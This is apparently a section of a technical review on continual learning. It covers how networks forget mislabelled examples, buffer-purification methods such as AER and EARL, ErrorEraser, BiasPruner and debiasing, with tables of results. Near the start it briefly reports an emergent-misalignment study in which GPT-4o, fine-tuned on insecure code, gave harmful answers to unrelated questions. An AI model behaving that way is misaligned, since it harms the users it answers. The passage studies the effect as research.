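Differences in how well models retain different kinds of content could also come partly from the size of the weight changes, since larger changes cause more forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model invented facts that contradicted what it already knew. Training for 24 steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples did.

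### Evidence from language models

Experiments on language models support parts of the explanation, though none of those below compares how quickly a model forgets wrong and correct facts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. After further training, the model trained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice.

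This result fits the idea that new data correct an old error best when they share its features. It also shows that a systematic error can fade quickly if later data consistently contradict it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model lost correct knowledge at the same rate.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that a model's correct knowledge about individuals collapsed within the first few hundred steps of training on facts about new ones. Training on subsets of the original data did not cause this collapse. As with images, forgetting depends greatly on whether the new data resemble the old.

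Shared features can also spread damage. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) updated selected facts in language models and checked related facts that the models had answered correctly before. Facts tied to well-connected subjects were more likely to become wrong. The paper also cites earlier findings that newly memorised obscure facts are especially hard to retain, which suggests that rare knowledge does not always fade slowly.

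All these tests measure forgetting from a model's outputs, which can change well before the underlying knowledge does. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal information about the rules deteriorated only after much longer training.

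There is good evidence that models forget random wrong labels sooner than correct ones when later data cover the same classes, have mostly correct labels and change the weights by a suitable amount. In class-incremental learning, models also seem to forget random errors early, but they may forget difficult and unusual examples with correct labels early too. To settle whether this forgetting helps, researchers would need to repeat the two-halves test with new classes in the second half, track mislabelled and rare examples separately, and record how often the network returns to the true label when it forgets a wrong one.

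## The view that brief forgetting can reveal wrong labels

Ordinary forgetting erases too many correct labels to be a reliable way to remove errors. It may still help find them, because networks tend to forget wrong labels first. A method could let a network forget briefly, record which stored examples it is losing, and then restore its earlier state. Millunzi and colleagues built Alternate Experience Replay (AER) on this idea in 2024. Its 2026 successor, EARL, uses essentially the same algorithm, tested on more kinds of data and label error.

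### Why replay hides the errors

The small-loss criterion works only while wrong labels have higher losses than correct ones. A single pass through the data preserves this difference, because the network has no time to memorise the errors, but it also leaves the network badly trained. On CIFAR-100 with 40% random noise, Millunzi and colleagues got 13.4% accuracy from one epoch. Training for 50 epochs raised accuracy but narrowed the difference in losses.

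Replay nearly closes the gap between correctly and wrongly labeled stored examples, because the network rehearses them until it fits both. For new photographs in the second task of CIFAR-10, the gap peaked after the first few epochs and then shrank. A continual learner also starts each task with features from earlier ones, so it fits new labels faster than an untrained network would, which shortens the period when the gap can reveal wrong labels.

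Filters that rely on the gap can therefore get worse with more training. CNLL, which its designers meant for a single pass, scored 38.1% on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise with one epoch per task and 35.5% with 50 epochs. Millunzi and colleagues adapted PuriDivER, which had a similar problem, by freezing the buffer after the first epoch of each task, while the losses were still informative. On CIFAR-100 at 40% noise, the adapted version scored 37.6%, compared with 24.4% for the original.

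### One cycle of forgetting and restoring

AER tries to reopen the gap instead of working around its disappearance. It alternates two kinds of epoch. In a replay epoch, the network trains on the current task and the buffer as usual, and the buffer's contents stay the same. A forgetting epoch has five steps:

1. Save a copy of the network's weights.
2. Train on the current task alone, without replay.
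3. At each batch, compute the loss on the stored examples. With no replay to hold them down, the losses on wrong labels rise faster than those on correct ones.
4. Use these losses to choose stored examples to remove, and replace them with low-loss examples from the batch.
5. At the end of the epoch, restore the saved weights, keep the new buffer and resume replay.

In the formula for ordinary replay, this means setting the buffer's weight $\beta$ to 1 in a replay epoch and 0 in a forgetting epoch.

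The method ranks examples by their loss during the pause. It doesn't calculate how far each loss has risen, so the pause helps only by spreading the losses apart. On CIFAR-10 they stayed far apart even in the replay epochs that followed.

### Which examples enter the buffer

A threshold, $\alpha$, sets the share of each batch that can't enter the buffer. At the usual setting of 75%, the method excludes the 24 examples with the highest losses in a batch of 32, and reservoir sampling chooses among the other eight. This leaves enough examples to fill the buffer. A CIFAR-100 task has 5,000 photographs, of which about 1,250 pass the threshold, and a buffer of 2,000 shared equally among ten tasks has room for 200 from each.

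Millunzi and colleagues varied the threshold on CIFAR-100 with random noise and a buffer of 2,000. The table gives final accuracy and buffer purity in per cent.

| Share of each batch discarded | Accuracy, 40% noise | Purity, 40% noise | Accuracy, 60% noise | Purity, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.0 | 65 | 15.3 | 44 |
| 25% | 32.0 | 75 | 17.4 | 49 |
| 50% | 36.9 | 86 | 20.7 | 61 |
| 75% | 40.4 | 98 | 26.3 | 87 |
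| 90% | 39.4 | 98 | 30.7 | 90 |

At 40% noise, discarding half of each batch left 14% of the buffer wrong, though it would have removed every error if the losses had ranked the examples perfectly. The method therefore needs to discard a much larger share of examples than the share that is mislabeled. A common alternative, which fits two bell curves to the losses and keeps the examples that probably belong to the lower one, reached a purity of only 73% at 40% noise and 52% at 60%.

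The best threshold depends on the noise rate, which is usually unknown. In the 2024 experiments, Millunzi and colleagues used 75% for every dataset without tuning it, which makes their results a more credible guide to practice.

### Which examples leave

Each new example replaces an old one in the buffer, which the method selects in two stages. It first selects whether to remove an example of the current task or of a past one. The probability of selecting the current task equals that task's share of the buffer, which prevents either group from dominating the buffer. For the current task, the method is most likely to remove examples with high losses, because their labels may be wrong, while for past tasks it is most likely to remove examples with low losses.

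The reason for the reversal is that checks during an earlier task should already have removed most of that task's wrong labels, so a high loss on an old example probably means that the photograph is difficult rather than mislabeled. Difficult photographs tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, and rehearsing them is especially useful.

Suppose a buffer holds six photographs, three from the current task (vehicles) and three from a past one (animals).

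| Stored photograph | Task | Label | Loss during the pause | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bus | Current | Correct | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| Bus half hidden by a tree | Current | Correct | 0.8 | 10% |
| Tram labelled "bus" | Current | Wrong | 3.0 | 37.5% |
| Clear otter | Past | Correct | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| Otter half under water | Past | Correct | 1.5 | 11.1% |
| Otter labelled "beaver" | Past | Wrong | 3.0 | 5.6% |

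Half the buffer belongs to the current task, so each group has a 50% chance of losing an example. Within the current task, the chance of removal is proportional to the loss. The tram accounts for 3.0 of a total of 4.0, or 75%, and half of that is 37.5%. For the past task, the table makes the chance proportional to one divided by the loss, which gives weights of 2, 0.67 and 0.33. The clear otter has two thirds of the total weight, and half of that is 33.3%. (This weighting is only an illustration. In the formula that Millunzi and colleagues print for old examples, two minus signs cancel, which would remove high-loss examples first. The table follows their description of the rule.)

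The rule works as intended on five of the six photographs. It is most likely to remove the mislabelled tram, then the clear otter, from which the network learns little. But it protects the mislabelled otter better than any other old example. The tram would get the same protection if it were not removed before its task ended.

### Results with different kinds of label error

Millunzi and colleagues tested EARL on CIFAR-100 with three sets of labels. One had random flips, one came from paid annotators who made real mistakes, and one came from the image-and-text model CLIP. They also used ANIMAL-10N, a set of web images of ten easily confused animals. They added EARL to ER-ACE, a form of replay that avoids lowering the scores of old classes while the network learns new ones. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

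| Method | Random flips (40% wrong) | Human labels (40% wrong) | CLIP labels (35% wrong) | Web animals (8% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on the noisy data | 38.5 | 47.7 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| ER-ACE, buffer of 500 | 12.6 | 25.5 | 30.5 | 31.9 |
| With EARL | 27.9 | 30.7 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| ER-ACE, buffer of 2,000 | 22.2 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 37.3 |
| With EARL | 40.4 | 38.5 | 41.0 | 38.7 |

EARL raised accuracy in every column, including when added to DER++. With random flips and the larger buffer, it did better than joint training on all the noisy data. But the gain on random flips is a poor guide to the gain on other errors. With 500 stored examples, EARL added 15 points on random flips but only five on human labels, although the noise rates are almost the same. It added less than three points on CLIP's labels.

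A likely reason is that the mistakes people and CLIP make are related to what the photograph shows, so a network learns them more easily and forgets them more slowly. In the two-halves test, networks took many epochs to forget random errors and far more to forget CLIP's errors. AER pauses replay for only one epoch at a time, so it can detect only the first rise in the losses.

EARL also worked on text. A network with a buffer of 5,000 examples learned six tasks in turn, most of them about whether one sentence follows from another. At 40% random noise, EARL raised buffer purity from 0.64 to 0.90 and accuracy from 54.9% to 63.0%. At 20% noise, it raised purity from 0.83 to 0.98 and accuracy from 64.4% to 69.6%.

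Networks already trained on a large image collection benefited too. At 40% random noise, EARL raised ER-ACE's accuracy from 76.4% to 93.6% on satellite pictures and from 52.2% to 56.0% on photographs of skin lesions. Both results beat joint training on the noisy labels. But joint training on clean labels reached 78.3% on the skin lesions, so the noise still lowered accuracy considerably.

Filtering can hurt performance when few labels are wrong, as Self-Purified Replay did on clean labels. EARL mostly avoids this. The table shows results, in per cent, for ER-ACE on CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 2,000.

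| Noise | Without EARL | With EARL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 49.8 |
| 5% random | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| 10% random | 42.4 | 46.6 |
| 20% random | 31.1 | 44.3 |
| 40% random | 22.2 | 40.4 |
| 60% random | 11.7 | 26.3 |
| 40% between similar classes | 20.9 | 30.3 |

With clean labels, EARL lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point. It raised accuracy by only one point at 5% noise, less than the "substantial improvements" that Millunzi and colleagues describe for low noise, but by over four points at 10%. At 40% random noise, EARL recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the errors.

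### How much of the gain comes from forgetting

EARL combines a threshold, a deletion rule and forgetting epochs, and the first two could work without the third. In 2024, Millunzi and colleagues added its parts one at a time on CIFAR-100 with 60% random noise.

| Version | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ER-ACE alone | 11.7 |
| With the threshold | 20.0 |
| With the threshold and the deletion rule | 21.7 |
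| With the threshold and forgetting epochs | 24.2 |
| With all three | 26.3 |

The threshold, an ordinary small-loss filter, accounts for more than half of the total gain. Forgetting epochs add about four or five points more. The parts also depend on one another, since the full method without its threshold reached only 15.3%.

Forgetting contributed much less on human label errors. When Millunzi and colleagues added forgetting epochs to EARL's selection rule, accuracy rose from 29.8% to 31.3% with 500 stored examples and from 38.0% to 38.8% with 2,000. These gains are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. With the smaller buffer, herding, a much older rule that stores the examples closest to the average of their class, did almost as well, reaching 30.1% with ordinary replay. PuriDivER's selection rule had much lower accuracy without forgetting epochs but gained more from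 them, rising from 19.5% to 23.5% with 500 examples and from 24.2% to 30.8% with 2,000.

The larger gain on random noise could come from better detection of errors, from less memorisation of wrong labels, or from both. The network discards half of its training by restoring the saved weights, so it has fewer chances to memorise wrong labels from the current task. Millunzi and colleagues found that alternating epochs greatly slowed the learning of those labels, and they think this helps by itself. A run with the threshold, ordinary replay and half as many epochs would help to separate the two effects.

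### The comparison with an adapted PuriDivER

The strongest competing method in the 2024 experiments was the adapted PuriDivER, which ends each task by training the network further on the buffer, treating suspicious labels with caution. Millunzi and colleagues report AER with and without a similar step, which they call consolidation. Consolidation trains on the buffer for 255 epochs and replaces each doubtful label with a blend of the given label and the network's own predictions. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 2,000 examples.

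| Method | 20% random | 40% random | 60% random | 20% between similar classes | 40% between similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted PuriDivER | 41.3 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 41.7 | 30.2 |
| AER | 44.3 | 38.6 | 26.3 | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AER with consolidation | 46.1 | 40.3 | 34.8 | 43.7 | 32.6 |

Before consolidation, the adapted PuriDivER was ahead of AER in three of the five columns, by less than one point each time. With consolidation, AER was ahead in all five. The second comparison is fairer because both methods then have a clean-up step. At 60% noise, that step added more than eight points.

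The lead over PuriDivER looks far larger in the EARL experiments, but they used a weaker baseline. PuriDivER scored 17.5% in those experiments on CIFAR-100 with 40% random noise and 2,000 stored examples, while the adapted version had scored 37.6% in 2024 with the same noise rate and buffer size.

Sun and colleagues independently tested AER's selection rule by combining it with ER-ACE and extra training on the buffer, in a setting where the network sees the data only once. PuriDivER did better than this combination, by 37.2% to 32.6% on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise and by 57.4% to 42.4% on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the selection rule has no advantage without the forgetting step. The result doesn't count against the forgetting step itself, which needs alternating epochs and so can't be used in a single pass.

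### Forgetting as a measurement

This method uses forgetting only as a measurement. Unlike the benign forgetting in the previous section, whatever the network loses in a forgetting epoch, right or wrong, is recovered when the method restores the weights at the end of the epoch. Only the buffer changes. Millunzi writes in the doctoral thesis *Learning under Noise and Compositionality* that restoring the model allows the method to use the difference in losses "purely for buffer purification".

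A pause in replay also damages correct knowledge of past tasks, and repeated pauses could leave the network worse off. Restoring the weights undoes this damage, and the method can still use the information from the pause.

Like most filters, the method cleans the buffer but not the weights. If a forgetting epoch exposes a wrong label, the method may replace the photograph, but restoring the weights also restores the memorised error. The network also keeps training on wrong labels in the current task.

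The view is therefore closer to filtering than its vocabulary suggests. On this view, as for defenders of filters, the buffer is the right place to intervene. It also offers an answer to one practical problem with filtering, that losses stop being informative once a network has trained long enough to be accurate.

### Training time and task boundaries

On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, AER took an hour and a half to train, the adapted PuriDivER nearly three hours, and the original more than five. Self-Purified Replay took about 109 times as long as AER, even after Millunzi and colleagues cut its training to a small fraction of the normal amount. It reached 26.3% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for AER.

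Plain replay is a harder standard for the method to meet because it doesn't discard any training. Millunzi describes the overhead of reloading the model and updating the buffer as negligible, and copying weights does take little compute. But with 50 epochs per task, only 25 contribute to the final weights, so keeping 50 would take 100. The results on clean labels suggest that small image classifiers can tolerate this loss. It would matter much more for a large model that takes a lot of compute to train, and the method can't run on a stream that the network sees only once.

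The method also needs to be told when one task ends and the next begins, because the deletion rule treats current and past examples in opposite ways. AImageLab's *ER ACE AER ABS*, the code's documentation, lists the method as compatible only with class-incremental and task-incremental learning. For plain replay, AImageLab also lists domain-incremental learning and a general setting. If data changed gradually, someone would have to choose where to place the boundary between tasks. Placing it too early would protect examples that the method had not yet checked properly.

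### Wrong labels that the deletion rule protects

Millunzi and colleagues accept that a few mislabelled examples from past tasks may stay in the buffer, but this understates the problem. Their clearest demonstration of the loss gap used photographs from the first task while the network was learning the second. The method reverses its deletion rule for exactly those examples, so a pause that exposes an old error also makes the method more likely to keep it.

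Whether this matters depends on how many wrong labels reach that stage. Suppose a buffer holds 2,000 old examples, and all the mislabeled examples have a high loss, as do the 20% of correctly labeled examples that are difficult. If 98% of the labels are correct (a purity of 98%), the high-loss examples include 40 mislabeled and 392 correctly labeled ones, so about nine in ten deserve protection. At 87%, the purity that EARL reached at 60% noise, they include 260 mislabeled and 348 correctly labeled ones, so protecting them all would mean that more than four in ten of the protected examples had wrong labels.

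Millunzi and colleagues tried removing high-loss examples from every task, old or new, on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise. This left the buffer badly unbalanced, with only the most recent classes getting a fair share of the slots. The buffer was also less pure than the one their two-sided rule produced. This is probably because a pause raises the losses on old classes generally, including those on correct labels. Loss alone therefore can't distinguish old examples that are mislabelled from those that were merely forgotten, and a rule based on it must either discard some correct labels or keep some wrong ones. This ambiguity led Sun and colleagues to compare neighbouring examples.

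## The view that learned errors should be deliberately erased

Filters miss some wrong labels and can't undo what the network has already learned from them. Methods such as EWC have no buffer to clean. People who favour erasure conclude that learned errors have to be removed from the weights.

*ErrorEraser* argues most directly for erasing learned errors. It holds that continual learning needs intentional forgetting as well as protection against forgetting, because protection alone preserves errors and passes them on to later tasks. It also considers training longer on each new task until the old errors fade, but objects that this takes more computation and may overfit the network to the new tasks.

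Erasure involves finding the errors and then removing them without damaging the rest. Some methods leave the finding to the user.

### Methods that are told what to forget

*Learning with Selective Forgetting* deletes whole classes that the user names, without keeping any of the original photographs. While the network learns a class $c$, it also trains on blended images:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)\,\xi_c$$

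Here $x$ is a photograph, $\xi_c$ is a pattern of randomly coloured squares assigned to the class, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network learns to label a blended otter photograph "otter", which associates the class with its pattern. After the task, the method keeps only the patterns. In later tasks, the network rehearses the patterns of the classes it should keep. The user discards the other patterns, and the network forgets their classes.

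A simpler approach is to apply distillation only to the kept classes. In the five-group test on 100 classes, this gave 81% accuracy on the kept classes, but accuracy on the deleted ones fell by only 59 points. When Shibata and colleagues used the patterns along with similarly restricted versions of distillation and EWC, accuracy was 75% on the kept classes and fell by 84 points on the deleted ones.

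Deleting an entire class removes too much when only some of its labels are wrong. If a fifth of the photographs labelled "beaver" show otters, deleting "beaver" also removes what the network learned from the other four fifths.

Xing, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning*, combine deletion with learning. The user names some classes to forget, some to keep and some to learn. To forget, the method raises the loss on the unwanted classes, $L_{forget}$, up to a limit $B$, by minimising

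$$\max(0,\;B-L_{forget})$$

together with the ordinary losses on everything else. Without the limit, the loss could rise indefinitely and make training unstable.

The order in which a model forgets old classes and learns new ones can affect whether the forgetting lasts. Xing and colleagues took an image classifier that knew 100 classes and made it forget five, which lowered its accuracy on those five from 84.4% to 0.4%. They then taught it five new classes from another dataset. Accuracy on the forgotten classes rose to between 71% and 81%, depending on the dataset, although this training included no photographs of them. When the classifier learned the new classes before forgetting the old ones, its accuracy on the forgotten classes ended at 0%.

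They attribute this to where the weights change. Learning mostly changed the early layers, which detect simple features, while forgetting mostly changed the late layers, which combine those features into objects. Later learning therefore changes the inputs to the late layers, which can undo the forgetting. The effect was much weaker in object detection, where the score on the forgotten classes fell from 44.5 to 3.4 and then recovered only to between 8 and 11.

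Learning before forgetting is only a temporary solution for a continual learner, because another task will follow. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, Xing and colleagues tried learning, then forgetting, then learning again. The second round of learning raised the score on the forgotten classes from almost zero to between 46 and 57, compared with 68 at the start.

### An early use of forgetting against wrong labels

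Someone who suspects that a dataset contains wrong labels usually can't say which ones they are. *SIGUA* (2018) was a forerunner of methods for this situation, although it was designed for ordinary training on one dataset. It uses gradient ascent on suspected errors. For examples whose labels look wrong, SIGUA moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, by a smaller step than in normal training:

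$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,(g_{trusted}-\gamma\, g_{suspect})$$

Here $g_{trusted}$ and $g_{suspect}$ are the gradients on the trusted and suspicious examples, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The network thus learns the trusted labels while it unlearns the suspicious ones, including any that are correct.

### How ErrorEraser finds and removes errors

*ErrorEraser* describes a plugin, meaning an addition to an existing continual-learning method such as EWC. The plugin looks for examples whose features are untypical of their label. It measures this with a normalizing flow, which is a chain of reversible functions that turns a complicated distribution into a simple bell curve. The density of a bell curve is known at every point, so following an example through the chain gives its density in the original distribution:

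$$\log p(x)=\log p_u\big(f(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here, $x$ is the example's features, $f$ is the whole chain and $p_u$ is the density of the bell curve. The last term corrects for how much the chain stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. The simplest flow for a single feature subtracts the mean $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, so $f(x)=(x-\mu)/\sigma$ and the correction is $-\log\sigma$. More flexible flows can fit distributions with several peaks.

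For each task, the plugin works as follows:

1. The classifier trains on the task as usual. The flow trains alongside it on features from the classifier's middle layers, and learns a separate distribution for each label. To avoid forgetting earlier classes, the flow also trains on features that it generates for them.
2. The flow generates artificial features, and the classifier trains on these as well, with more weight on the typical ones.
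3. At the end of the task, the plugin computes the density of every training example and selects those below a threshold, such as the lowest few per cent.
4. It adds one output to the classifier for a meaningless extra class, and fine-tunes the classifier to put the selected examples in that class.
5. It deletes the extra output, and the next task begins.

Step 4 is meant to move the suspicious examples away from the real classes. These examples already lie at the edge of their class, so the move should have little effect on typical examples, according to *ErrorEraser*.

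### A two-class example

Suppose a task has two classes, otters and beavers, and the classifier produces a single feature. For photographs labelled "otter", the flow has learned a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. For those labelled "beaver", the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Photograph | Given label | Feature | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical otter | Otter | 3.1 | 0.78 |
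| Typical beaver | Beaver | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Otter half under water | Otter | 1.8 | 0.045 |
| White otter | Otter | 4.4 | 0.016 |
| Beaver | Otter (wrong) | 1.4 | 0.005 |

A threshold of 0.01 selects only the mislabelled beaver. A threshold of 0.02 also selects the white otter, whose label is correct.

Suppose the network has memorised the wrong label for the beaver. Its score is 2 for "otter" and 1 for "beaver", which gives "otter" a probability of 73%. The extra output starts with a score of 0. Assume that each training step changes the scores directly, by the gradient $p_k-y_k$ from the first section. Fine-tuning towards the extra class then lowers both real scores, and lowers "otter" faster because its probability is higher. The table compares the probability of "otter" after the plugin deletes the extra output with the probability after gradient ascent on the label "otter".

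| Probability of "otter" (%) | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, then deleted | 73 | 64 | 59 | 57 |
| Gradient ascent | 73 | 61 | 42 | 19 |

The extra class removes much of the wrong label's lead, but that label stays ahead however many steps follow. Gradient ascent soon makes the network answer "beaver". But if the plugin selected the white otter by mistake, the extra class would leave its correct label in the lead, while gradient ascent would make the network mislabel it.

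In a real network, each step changes weights that many photographs share. The order can therefore also reverse with the extra class, if fine-tuning damages the memorised detail more than the general pattern. Or very little may change, because fine-tuning can reduce its loss by raising the extra output's score on every photograph, and deleting that output would then undo most of the effect.

### What the plugin achieved

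The main tests divide CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and the network is given each photograph's task. At "50% noise", half the trucks, birds, deer and cats are labeled as a similar class. The other six classes keep their labels, so at most 20% of all labels are wrong.

*ErrorEraser* summarises each result in a combined score:

$$S=\frac{n\,A_1A_2}{A_1+n\,A_2+F}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $A_1$ the average accuracy just after each task, $A_2$ the final average accuracy and $F$ the average forgetting. *ErrorEraser* calls $S$ a harmonic mean of the three measures, but a perfect network would score only 83.3 out of 100 on five tasks. The score also depends mostly on $A_1$. If both accuracies are 70% and forgetting is 10 points, the score is 57. Raising $A_1$ by ten points would then add 6.7, while either raising $A_2$ by ten points or eliminating forgetting would add only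 1.4. The score is therefore a poor measure of what the network retains, and final accuracy is more useful.

At 50% noise, the plugin raised EWC's combined score from 53.3 to 64.8. The table shows final accuracy in per cent for four methods and, in brackets, forgetting in points.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean labels, no plugin | 50% noise, no plugin | 50% noise, with plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 74.9 (14.5) | 69.5 (12.1) | 78.3 (3.4) |
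| Distillation | 77.4 (9.1) | 68.6 (13.0) | 72.7 (8.8) |
| DER++ | 80.2 (10.4) | 68.4 (25.9) | 68.6 (9.3) |
| HAT | 74.8 (15.0) | 54.6 (1.3) | 73.4 (33.2) |

EWC gained almost nine points of final accuracy, but DER++ gained almost nothing. At lower noise rates, the plugin reduced DER++'s final accuracy, from 79.8% to 75.9% at 10% noise and from 73.8% to 67.7% at 30%.

The plugin was more accurate and much faster than two filters in the same set-up. At 50% noise, final accuracy was 78.3% for EWC with the plugin, 73.9% for Self-Purified Replay and 72.0% for CNLL. A task took about 40 seconds without any protection against noise, 70 seconds with the plugin, 700 with CNLL and 20,000 with Self-Purified Replay.

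The gains nearly disappeared on WebVision, the web images with naturally occurring errors. With EWC, the combined score rose from 42.7 to 43.7 and final accuracy from 50.7% to 51.3%. *ErrorEraser* describes its 14 WebVision classes as seven random pairs in one place and as five tasks in another. If each task was a pair, these networks barely did better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

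### Whether the gain comes from removing errors

EWC did better on noisy labels with the plugin (a combined score of 64.8) than on clean labels without it (57.9). Removing every effect of the noise should only bring the network back to about the clean result, so the plugin must also help in some other way.

The CIFAR-100 results are stronger evidence of this. With five tasks, 50% noise barely lowered EWC's final accuracy, so there was very little lost accuracy to recover. The plugin still raised it from 32.8% to 51.4%, possibly because the artificial features from the flow act as extra training data. Running the plugin on clean labels would show how much of the gain is unrelated to errors, but *ErrorEraser* doesn't report such a run.

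It does report what happens when the plugin's parts are added one at a time to EWC, at 30% noise.

| Version | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 80.0 | 12.3 | 66.1 |
| With training on artificial features | 81.6 | 4.1 | 68.2 |
| With erasure as well | 82.4 | 3.0 | 69.3 |

Erasure itself adds less than one point of accuracy, about half as much as the artificial features do. The baseline is also puzzling, because plain EWC reaches 80.0% in this comparison but only 71.7% in the main results at the same noise rate. The whole plugin therefore adds about two points in this comparison and ten in the main results.

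*ErrorEraser* also does not report how many of the selected examples were mislabelled, or how many mislabelled examples the plugin missed. The researchers could have counted both, because they changed the labels themselves. The paper does report that selecting a larger share of the data lowered performance slightly, and suggests that the plugin was then erasing correct knowledge.

Like the filters, the flow could miss systematic errors. When half the cats are labelled "dog", that label covers 5,000 dogs and 2,500 cats. If the classifier's features separate the two animals, a flow that can fit several peaks would assign a high density to many of the mislabelled cats and the lowest densities to unusual photographs of either animal.

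With the plugin, HAT's forgetting rose from 1.3 to 33.2 points. Part of this rise is harmless, because HAT alone was barely better than guessing on the noisy data and had little to forget. But HAT with the plugin also forgot more than twice as much as HAT on clean labels. *ErrorEraser* attributes this to HAT's rigid masks, which limit how much later tasks can improve earlier ones. The erasure step could also be responsible, since its loss has no term that protects earlier tasks.

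The figures can't settle this because they are inconsistent. *ErrorEraser* defines forgetting as a task's average accuracy from when the network learned it until the last task, minus its final accuracy. By that definition, HAT's figures imply an average accuracy of at least 108% on the first four tasks earlier in training.

The plugin erases errors at the end of each task, while the task's data are still available. It therefore never needs old data, but it can't correct an error that someone discovers a year later. The need to correct such errors is one of the main reasons for wanting to erase errors from weights.

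While the data are still available, a simpler option is to discard the selected examples and train on the task again. With the small network in these tests, this would take about 40 seconds more per task. Erasure might be worthwhile for a model that is expensive to train, but only if it did at least as well as retraining.

### Removing the units that carry a misleading pattern

BiasPruner deals with spurious correlations, where the labels are correct and there are no wrong examples to find. Bayasi and colleagues designed it to remove the parts of the network that respond to the misleading pattern. They first make the network rely on that pattern as much as possible, using the loss

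$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is 0.7. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by $p^q$. An example that the network already gets right with 90% probability keeps 93% of its influence, and one at 10% keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on easy examples, which tend to be those that fit the misleading pattern.

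Suppose most seals in the training photographs are on ice. The biased network confidently recognises these seals and confidently misclassifies seals on beaches. BiasPruner measures how much each unit's response varies across an image. The unit's bias score is its average variation on the confidently recognised photographs minus its average on the misclassified ones. A unit that detects ice might average 0.9 on the recognised photographs and 0.1 on the others, for a bias score of 0.8. A unit that detects flippers might average 0.5 on both and score zero.

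BiasPruner then removes the 60% of units with the highest scores. It fine-tunes the remaining subnetwork with extra weight on difficult examples and freezes it for that task. Later tasks can use the frozen units without changing them and can retrain the removed ones. At test time, BiasPruner runs every subnetwork and uses the one with the strongest response, so the computation needed for each prediction grows with the number of tasks.

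In 2025, Bayasi and colleagues extended their tests, first examining how bias spreads between two tasks on photographs of skin conditions. An unprotected network's accuracy on the balanced second task was 56.6% after a first task that linked skin tone to diagnosis, and 72.1% after a balanced one. Some of this difference may come from the amount of data, because they created the bias by removing images.

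They then tested BiasPruner on full medical datasets, where the possible biases were skin tone, age and gender. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The methods in the second row balance the training data using recorded patient attributes, which BiasPruner doesn't need.

| Method | Skin conditions (skin tone) | Skin lesions (age) | Chest X-rays (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best continual-learning method | 42.8 | 82.9 | 45.8 |
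| Best method with balanced data | 50.8 | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| BiasPruner | 51.2 | 85.8 | 50.7 |
| BiasPruner, units removed at random | 50.8 | 84.2 | 49.8 |
| BiasPruner, no extra weight on difficult examples | 48.1 | 79.2 | 46.8 |

BiasPruner was the most accurate method on all three datasets, though on the first it only slightly beat the best method with balanced data. Its advantage in fairness was clearest on skin conditions, where its demographic parity ratio was 0.33, compared with 0.23 for the best competing continual-learning method. This ratio compares how often a network predicts a class for different groups of patients, and equals 1 when the rates are equal.

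The last two rows suggest that choosing which units to remove matters little. Removing units at random lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points and left the fairness ratio almost unchanged, at 0.328 instead of 0.331 on skin conditions. Without the extra weight on difficult examples, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points and the ratio fell to 0.247.

In a further test, Bayasi and colleagues froze the trained networks and tried to predict patients' skin tone, age and gender from the internal features. The predictions scored between 0.63 and 0.83 for versions of BiasPruner without the weighted loss, and between 0.49 and 0.67 for the version with it, where 0.5 is guessing. The network seems to become less biased mainly because the weighted loss makes it train harder on the exceptions. As with *ErrorEraser*, the deletion the method is named for accounts for a small part of the benefit.

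### Encouraging benign forgetting during training

Correcting a bias in one task can damage knowledge of earlier ones. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) argue in *Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias* that methods need to prevent both the transfer of bias and catastrophic forgetting. Jeon and colleagues pursue both aims. Their method generates internal representations of earlier data and trains on them to prevent malignant forgetting. To encourage benign forgetting, it uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered versions of the same input similarly. It makes some of the alterations to the network's features instead of the image, which should make features that depend on an accidental detail less useful to the network.

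Jeon and colleagues report that the method works well on biased data, but it did poorly in a later test by Capitani and colleagues. The test used photographs of faces in eight tasks, such as deciding whether a person is wearing a necklace. In each task, 95% of the training photographs with the attribute showed people of the same gender. Capitani and colleagues took the accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy in each task, such as women without necklaces, and averaged it over the tasks, a measure on which guessing would score 50%.

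| Method | Worst group (%) | All groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14.9 | 60.1 |
| DER++ | 21.8 | 61.3 |
| Jeon and colleagues' method | 19.4 | 62.3 |
| Capitani and colleagues' method | 58.8 | 71.4 |

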